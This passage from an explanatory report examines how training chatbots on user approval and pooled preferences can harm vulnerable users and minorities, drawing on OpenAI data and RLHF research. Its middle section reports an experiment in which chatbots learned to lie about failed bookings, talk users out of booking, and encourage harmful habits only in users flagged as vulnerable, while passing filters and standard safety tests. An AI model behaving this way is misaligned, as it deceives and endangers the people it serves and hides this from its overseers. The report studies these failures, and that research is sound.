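These reasons deserve to be taken seriously. Someone who has organized their work around a tool loses something when the company removes it overnight, even if the replacement scores better on tests. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't prove harm, and someone who finds it comforting may be right that it helps. The protesters also weren't asking for the sycophantic April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn three months earlier. One post that Lai quotes compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent", and any operator who overrides users' approval for the users' own good has to answer that objection.

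OpenAI also had evidence that the old model was worse for people in danger. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory answers in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. To try to meet both concerns, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and it found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests.

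On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* confirms that the retirement took place on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

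The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say which users it is a percentage of. After August 2025, only paying users could select GPT-4o. If the percentage covers all users and one in twenty of them pays, then 2% of those who had the option chose GPT-4o on a given day. A daily figure also misses people who used the model once a week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.1% of daily users could easily be several hundred thousand people.

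### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

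Detecting such rare cases is difficult, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably. Suppose 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would flag 450 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The operator would report a rate of 0.075% instead of 0.05%, and 40% of the flagged users would not be in crisis.

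The estimates also measure risk, not harm done by the chatbot. People have mental-health crises for many reasons, and ChatGPT may have helped some users in crisis. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 became the default, so they don't show how many vulnerable people used the April version of GPT-4o.

The shares are similar in size to the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o, but the figures don't show whether they were the same people. OpenAI's estimates cover all of ChatGPT without a breakdown by model, and Wu deliberately made no inferences about the psychological state of individual protesters. Some people may belong to both groups, but a novelist may miss GPT-4o's style without being in distress, and someone whose delusions the model encouraged may never have heard of the protest.

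The similar sizes show that OpenAI didn't set priorities by group size alone. It treated a group of 0.1% as small enough to justify retiring a model, but it asked more than 170 clinicians to help improve answers for groups of 0.07% and 0.15%. This is reasonable if a wrong answer in a crisis does far more harm than the loss of a favourite model. An average that counts every dissatisfied user equally doesn't reflect that difference in harm.

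In September 2025, OpenAI had also begun to move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This can protect someone who would never complain, but it also affects people the detector flags by mistake. About 8% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about this and similar changes to how the model behaved.

Heavy users may be especially at risk. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more. Heavy users also have more opportunities to rate answers, so if they approve of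 replies that are bad for them, their ratings will influence training more than their numbers would suggest.

### An experiment with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once in April, so the episode can't show what training on approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated that effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

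Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations with simulated users, who rated its messages from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes answers like the good examples more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it doesn't require two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

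The experiment had four settings. At first, all simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourages the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Claims success or steers the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leaves out the risks |
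| Politics | The user asks about a political topic | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

Realistically, not everyone seeking help would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The other 98% gave higher ratings to honest advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user's background and character, which described the 2% as easily led or too dependent on its advice and the others as independent. After training, it encouraged harmful habits in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users who had almost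 the same background and problem but different characters.

The small size of the group offered little protection because the chatbot could treat the groups differently. In the retention model, a service had to choose one setting for everybody, so the larger group's preferences won. Here, a harmful answer to the 2% costs nothing in the ratings of the 98%. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current user belongs to the vulnerable group, given everything the chatbot has seen. Encouragement raises the expected rating if

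$$\pi\,a > (1-\pi)\,b$$

where $a$ is how much higher a vulnerable user rates encouragement than honest advice, and $b$ is how much lower anyone else rates it. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, encouragement pays once $\pi$ exceeds 50%. Without any information about the user, $\pi$ is 2%, and honest advice gets the better rating. But if a remark in the user's notes is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, $\pi$ rises above 50%. A chatbot that remembers more about its users can therefore target a smaller group. OpenAI likewise found that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

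The chatbot could identify vulnerable users even without an explicit description of them as gullible. In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable. In one test, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from their later replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users, so some people who had never rewarded such answers received them too.

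### Filtering and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases the filter let through.

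Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so an operator who relied on those tests would have thought the safety training had worked.

Even without the added safety training, the chatbots trained on user feedback often scored about the same on these tests as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Nothing in the test questions suggested a vulnerable user, so the chatbot answered them as it would answer the other 98%.

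### What simulated users can show

Simulated users let Williams and colleagues run a controlled experiment that would have been dangerous with real people. The researchers could vary the share of vulnerable users and give the same problem to users with different character traits. The results are strong evidence that training on user approval can produce targeted harm and that ordinary tests can miss it.

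The experiments by Williams and colleagues can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the results don't show how many real people would. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The simulated users also rated every message, whereas real users rate very few. The chatbot was trained only on user approval, while a company like OpenAI also uses other reward signals.

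Sparse ratings might weaken the effect by giving the chatbot less to learn from. They could also strengthen it if the few users who give enthusiastic ratings are unusually vulnerable. Suppose an operator trains only on the most positive 6.25% of all conversations. If the vulnerable 2% of users always give top ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the positive examples.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using an automated system that protects users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

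In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average. This supports the simulation's central assumption that people sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them. It doesn't show that Claude learned to target such people, and the ratings come only from users who chose to give feedback. Those users may also have been right to be satisfied, since Sharma and colleagues could usually identify only a potential for harm.

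Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A rating collected a week later might have recorded this regret, which came too late to show in a thumbs up given straight after the answer. But even a later rating depends on the user recognising the harm, which someone with a persistent delusion may not do.

### Tests for rare harms

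Even a large A/B test can miss a problem that affects 0.07% of users. A test with 100,000 users per version would include about 70 affected users in each group. Even if all 70 who received the new version switched from approval to disapproval, overall approval in that group would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. With one rating per user and approval around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two versions is about 0.18 points, so the operator couldn't distinguish the drop from chance.

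OpenAI's October 2025 tests instead used conversations chosen because a model was likely to handle them badly. Each of the three test sets contained more than 1,000 conversations. An automated system scored the answers, and clinicians separately compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

| Topic | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
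|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The earlier GPT-5 appears to be the version of 15 August, which had shown no increase in sycophancy on OpenAI's internal tests when the company made it warmer. It nevertheless gave acceptable answers in only 27% of the conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. OpenAI selected these conversations for their difficulty, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The clinicians' comparison is a useful check on the automated scores, though pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

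User preferences can fail to show that a change helps a small group, just as they can fail to show that it harms one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. On difficult test cases, these notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. An operator who kept only changes that users preferred would therefore have had no reason to keep the notes.

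Difficult test cases can reveal a targeted fault only if they contain the clue that triggers it. Clinicians would think to include signs of psychosis, but nobody would think to include a preference for the colour red. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend examining flagged answers to the kinds of conversations used in training, where such clues occur. An operator could also give the chatbot the same message with many different user histories and look for answers that change without good reason. Someone other than the user would then have to judge which changes are harmful, but GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings.

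## Reward models trained on pooled preferences

Even if every user gave feedback and nobody approved of harmful answers, people would still disagree about which of two good answers is better. Some want a short reply, for example, and others want the background explained. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which trained annotators disagreed with each other or with the researchers 23% to 37% of the time. The usual way of training a chatbot on human judgements combines these conflicting preferences into one score, which can erase the preferences of a minority group.

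### One reward for everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. First, a company trains a language model on good example answers to produce the "reference model". It then shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and trains a reward model to give higher scores to the preferred answers. Finally, it trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

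Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. The reward model's scores fit these preferences best when $r(A) - r(B) = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The gap would be the same if each person chose A 70% of the time, because the reward model has no record of who made which choice.

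Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that training on pooled comparisons averages the preferences of the groups:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_u \eta_u\, P_u(A \succ B)$$

Here $P_u$ describes the preferences of group *u*, and $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons, which may differ from its share of users. If users are evenly split but those who prefer A supply 70% of the comparisons, the fitted gap is again 0.85, this time because of reporting bias. If 70% of users prefer A, the gap is accurate, and the minority has little influence because the average weights groups by size.

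The choice of participants can change which chatbot ranks first. Suppose 60% of Americans prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y, but only 30% of people elsewhere do. If three quarters of the participants are American, X wins 52.5% of the comparisons. If half are American, X wins 45%, so Y ranks first.

Nobody can check whether pooled ratings neglect a group if the ratings are anonymous. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) allows this check because it links every rating to a pseudonymous participant with a detailed profile. Its 1,500 participants include samples that match the UK and US censuses. The dataset focuses on value-laden and culturally controversial topics, and participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Researchers can recompute a ranking for different mixes of participants, but reweighting can't show what people who don't speak English would prefer, because all the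 participants are English-speaking crowdworkers.

### Preference collapse

In the last stage of RLHF, the company looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities are from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

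$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the two-answer example, training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives A.

| How often the reference model gives A | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 98% |

With a uniform reference model and a penalty weight of 1, the chatbot reproduces the 70/30 split. With a weight of 0.1, the 30% almost never get the answer they prefer, even though the reward model has measured everyone's preferences correctly.

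Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse" but attribute it mainly to the reference model, whose existing leanings carry over into the trained chatbot. The bottom row shows that, with a penalty weight of 1, a reference model that rarely gives A can even override the majority.

The experiment tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length is one likely reason, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. This makes the experiment weak evidence that minority opinions vanish. A chatbot can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so a large difference in probability between two wordings doesn't show that it has stopped expressing either opinion.

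Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to $-\log \pi(y)$. In the example, the chatbot would then give A 70% of the time, regardless of the reference model. But applying the bonus directly also encouraged nonsense. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is usually lower for more natural text, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to answers with a reasonably high probability under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average answer more than doubled in length.

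Users also may not want the model to match the split. Suppose 70% of users always want A, 30% always want B, and a user who gets the other answer counts as failed.

| How often the chatbot gives A | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 30% | 100% |
| 70% of the time | 42% | 70% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Always giving A minimizes average loss, and giving each answer half the time minimizes worst-group loss. Matching the annotators' split is a compromise between the two, but a bad one for factual questions, because if 30% of annotators preferred a false answer, the chatbot would give it 30% of the time.

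### Hidden context and the Borda count

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons removes information about the grant, which makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

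Suppose that 80% of the students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 50 points. Including the information has an average benefit of 9.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The comparisons would look the same if the low-income students gained only 1 point.

Income is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison:

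$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B.

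In this case the Borda count helps the minority, who rank A last, but the result is fragile. If the company had compared only A and B, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and leave A in first place with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

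They also prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This may describe careless clicking well, but not the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

The paper's own method, distributional preference learning, at least detects the problem. It gives each answer a range of scores. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer and predicts

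$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. From this, a company can calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. On a public dataset from Anthropic, $r^2$ was 0.89 for comparisons that annotators made on helpfulness and 0.77 for those they made on harmlessness. When Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two without labels, it fell to 0.53. A company could use a low $r^2$ as a warning that its users disagree, even if it knows nothing about who they are, but it would still have to find out what they disagree about.

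### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving each group its own reward model instead of pooling preferences. They prove that a chatbot trained on a single reward must fall short of what is best for a minority group with distinctive preferences. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group differs more from the others and as its share of the comparisons shrinks.

A company can use MaxMin-RLHF without knowing the groups in advance, as long as it links each comparison to a person and chooses the number of groups. The algorithm starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden groups.

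The second part of the method trains one chatbot for everybody with the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm calculates each group's average reward, finds the lowest and updates the chatbot to raise it. This is the same principle as group DRO, applied to rewards instead of errors.

In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

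The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated groups with opposite preferences. In one pair, one group wanted answers a young schoolchild could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could understand. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices for this pair.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
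|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of only 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than guessing. Of the other two pairs of groups, one was split between concise and informative answers, and the other between friendly and unfriendly ones. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained chatbot beat the original Tulu2-7B by the minority's standards.

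| Minority's preference | One reward, 10:1 | One reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level answers | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Informative answers | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Unfriendly answers | 45% | 53% | 56% |

MaxMin-RLHF did best in all three cases, but the 10:1 comparison overstates its advantage, because it seems to have learned its own reward models from groups of equal size. Its win rate was 2 to 8 points higher than that of a single reward model trained on equal groups, but with only 50 test prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that pooling harms a minority, but it barely tests whether MaxMin-RLHF can help a small minority.

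### When the minority is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when it made up about 20% of the data.

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's rewards only from that group's comparisons, so the uncertainty in those rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from the group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its rewards are about ten times as uncertain as if it had supplied them all. Max-min training may correctly target this group as the worst off but train the chatbot towards a poor estimate of what the group wants. The same applies to a large group whose members rarely give feedback.

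SharedRep-RLHF, the remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, assumes that the groups have some preferences in common. It writes the parameters of each group's reward model as

$$\theta_u = B\, w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes traits that might matter to anyone, such as accuracy or brevity, and the algorithm learns it from everyone's comparisons. The weights $w_u$ describe how much each trait matters to group *u*. There are few of them, so the algorithm can learn them from less data. Training then follows the max-min objective as before.

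Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority cared mostly about positive ones but also somewhat about length. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

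| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Max-min training scored 0.81 on reviews and about 0.42 on mathematics when it used the true rewards instead of learned ones. SharedRep-RLHF closed a substantial part of the gap for the smallest groups, but on mathematics it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%. The mathematics scores are erratic. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, and SharedRep-RLHF generally did worse with more data from the minority. Differences between training runs may explain some of this, so the results for any single minority share are weak evidence on their own.

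Sharing data helps only to the extent that the groups have something in common, and both tasks were designed so that they did. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the company already knows who belongs to each group, although they suggest that clustering could identify the members.

### Group-robust direct preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group principle without training separate reward models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. DPO uses the solution of the RLHF problem in reverse. If a trained chatbot's probabilities depend on the rewards, the rewards can be expressed through its probabilities. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

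$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The group-robust version applies group DRO to this loss and corrects for differences in the amount of data. It also adds the group's name or description to the prompt. The chatbot can therefore answer each group differently, whereas MaxMin-RLHF looks for one compromise.

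Ramesh and colleagues tested a close variant on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The variant improved results for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, equalising the amount of data would not have been enough.

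The experiment also shows how defining groups by country can hide minorities within each country. For each question, the training data treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one. Even if the method served Nigeria well overall, Nigerians who preferred a different answer had no influence.

### The 2026 study of preference averaging

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters to isolate the effect of pooling. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters followed these preferences 80% to 85% of the time.

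The study represented each rater by the average content and length of the answers they preferred, then sorted the raters into three clusters. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The study then replaced the pooled reward model with a separate one for each cluster.

| Group | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, separate |
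|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The large gains for modes 0 and 2 show that pooling can serve some groups poorly even when all groups are the same size. Gopinadh and colleagues call mode 1 the majority and the others minorities, but the study created three equal groups, so these labels can't refer to size. The study therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a group is small.

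The smaller gap is also less certain than the higher accuracy. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, which left only about 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of about 10 points for each group's accuracy. Sorting a new rater into a cluster requires some of that rater's own choices. The paper doesn't explain whether these were separate from the choices used to test the reward models, and any overlap would inflate the accuracy. The study didn't train a chatbot, so it can't show whether users would have received better answers.

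### Objections to helping the worst-off group

Finding the group with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards between groups, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't justify. Suppose one group's reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and another group's gives the reverse. Ignoring the penalty, the max-min solution is to give each answer half the time. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change that group's predicted choices, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the first group now always has the lower reward, so the chatbot always gives A.

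A company can remove this arbitrary constant by measuring how far each group falls short of its own best result, but the size of the gaps remains a problem. If members of one group choose A 90% of the time and members of another choose B 60% of the time, the formula gives the first group a gap of 2.2 between the answers and the second a gap of only 0.4. Minimising the larger shortfall would mean giving A about 84% of the time. The first group's larger gap may mean that its members care more, but it may also mean only that they answer more consistently.

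Group-robust DPO avoids the arbitrary constant because its loss contains only differences, but it has trouble with groups whose preferences are inconsistent. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 for a group that splits 60/40 and 0.33 for one that splits 90/10. The algorithm may therefore keep giving the first group extra weight after its loss can go no lower, much as ordinary DRO gives extra weight to mislabelled cases.

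Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm sorted all users correctly after four rounds, but those users were designed to have opposite tastes. Real people may agree with one group about length and another about politics. If a company looks for two groups in a population split 70/29/1, the algorithm will probably merge the smallest group with one of the others, and the max-min objective will then not protect it.

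A very small group with its own reward model can have too much influence, as it can under worst-group loss. If ten of 10,000 users want B and the rest want A, the max-min solution is still to give each answer half the time, which raises average loss from 0.1% to 50%. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a max-min objective can be overly conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group against average performance. A company could also set a minimum group size, but it can't tell from the comparisons which setting or minimum size is right.

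Some preferences shouldn't be served at all. The group that wanted unfriendly answers is harmless, but the same algorithm would give priority to users who want a chatbot to confirm their delusions if their reward was the lowest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It is probably best to rule out harmful answers first and apply the max-min objective only to the rest. A minority's wishes deserve weight where people can reasonably disagree, such as on how long an answer should be, but not when the answer would put someone in danger.

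### Personalisation and its costs

The conflict between groups largely disappears if the chatbot can give different people different answers. In the 70/30 example, if the chatbot correctly predicted what each user wanted, its average loss and worst-group loss would both be zero. The company wouldn't need to compare rewards between groups, and ten unusual users couldn't change the answers for everyone else.

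To personalise its answers, a chatbot first has to learn what each user wants, which takes personal data and enough feedback. People who rarely give feedback would mostly get the default answer, which would still come from pooled training. Personalisation can also cause harm that pooling prevents, as it did for the vulnerable 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, also object that a chatbot that adapts to every user may express a wide range of views across the population while each user hears only their own. They argue that a chatbot should point out when reasonable people disagree, and should change its position in response to new evidence or arguments but not because a user is annoyed. In small tests on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the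 user's view without giving good reasons.

This suggests a partial alternative to personalisation for questions of value, where one answer can explain both A and B. It doesn't help when the disagreement is about length or difficulty, since an answer can't be both brief and exhaustive. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that users unhappy with the chatbot's position tend to prefer a reply that gives in, so this alternative may also be hard to train with ordinary ratings.

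## Databases of harm reports

Unlike anonymous ratings, reports that describe both the harm and the person harmed can show whether a product fails one group more often than others, if someone analyses the reports together. Two American databases differ in this respect.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about companies such as lenders and debt collectors and forwards each one to the company, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this design settles complaints one at a time. They know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns across complaints, although several academic studies have found troubling ones. Consumers' published accounts have also informed several ProPublica investigations, according to Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed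 to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*.

Outsiders now have less access to the CFPB's complaint data. The bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. It blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers and changed its complaint portal (Berry (2026), *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). In August 2026 it said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts because they are one-sided (Berry (2026), *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It is also ending its data visualisations, and consumer advocates warn that the public will find it harder to see patterns of alleged misconduct (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

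Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Manufacturers and health professionals must report such problems, and patients may also do so. The agencies analyse the reports as a whole, looking for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, but they can still overlook a subgroup at first. In early 2021, doctors described cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid-19 vaccination. Only later analyses established that the added risk was mainly to young men.

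### Comparing shares of reports with shares of people

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that could have found this pattern sooner. It compares each group's share of the reports, $\mu_G$, with its share of everyone who could have reported, $\mu_G^0$. For VAERS, that means everyone who received the vaccine. For each group, the test chooses between two hypotheses:

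$$H_0:\ \mu_G < \beta\,\mu_G^0 \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

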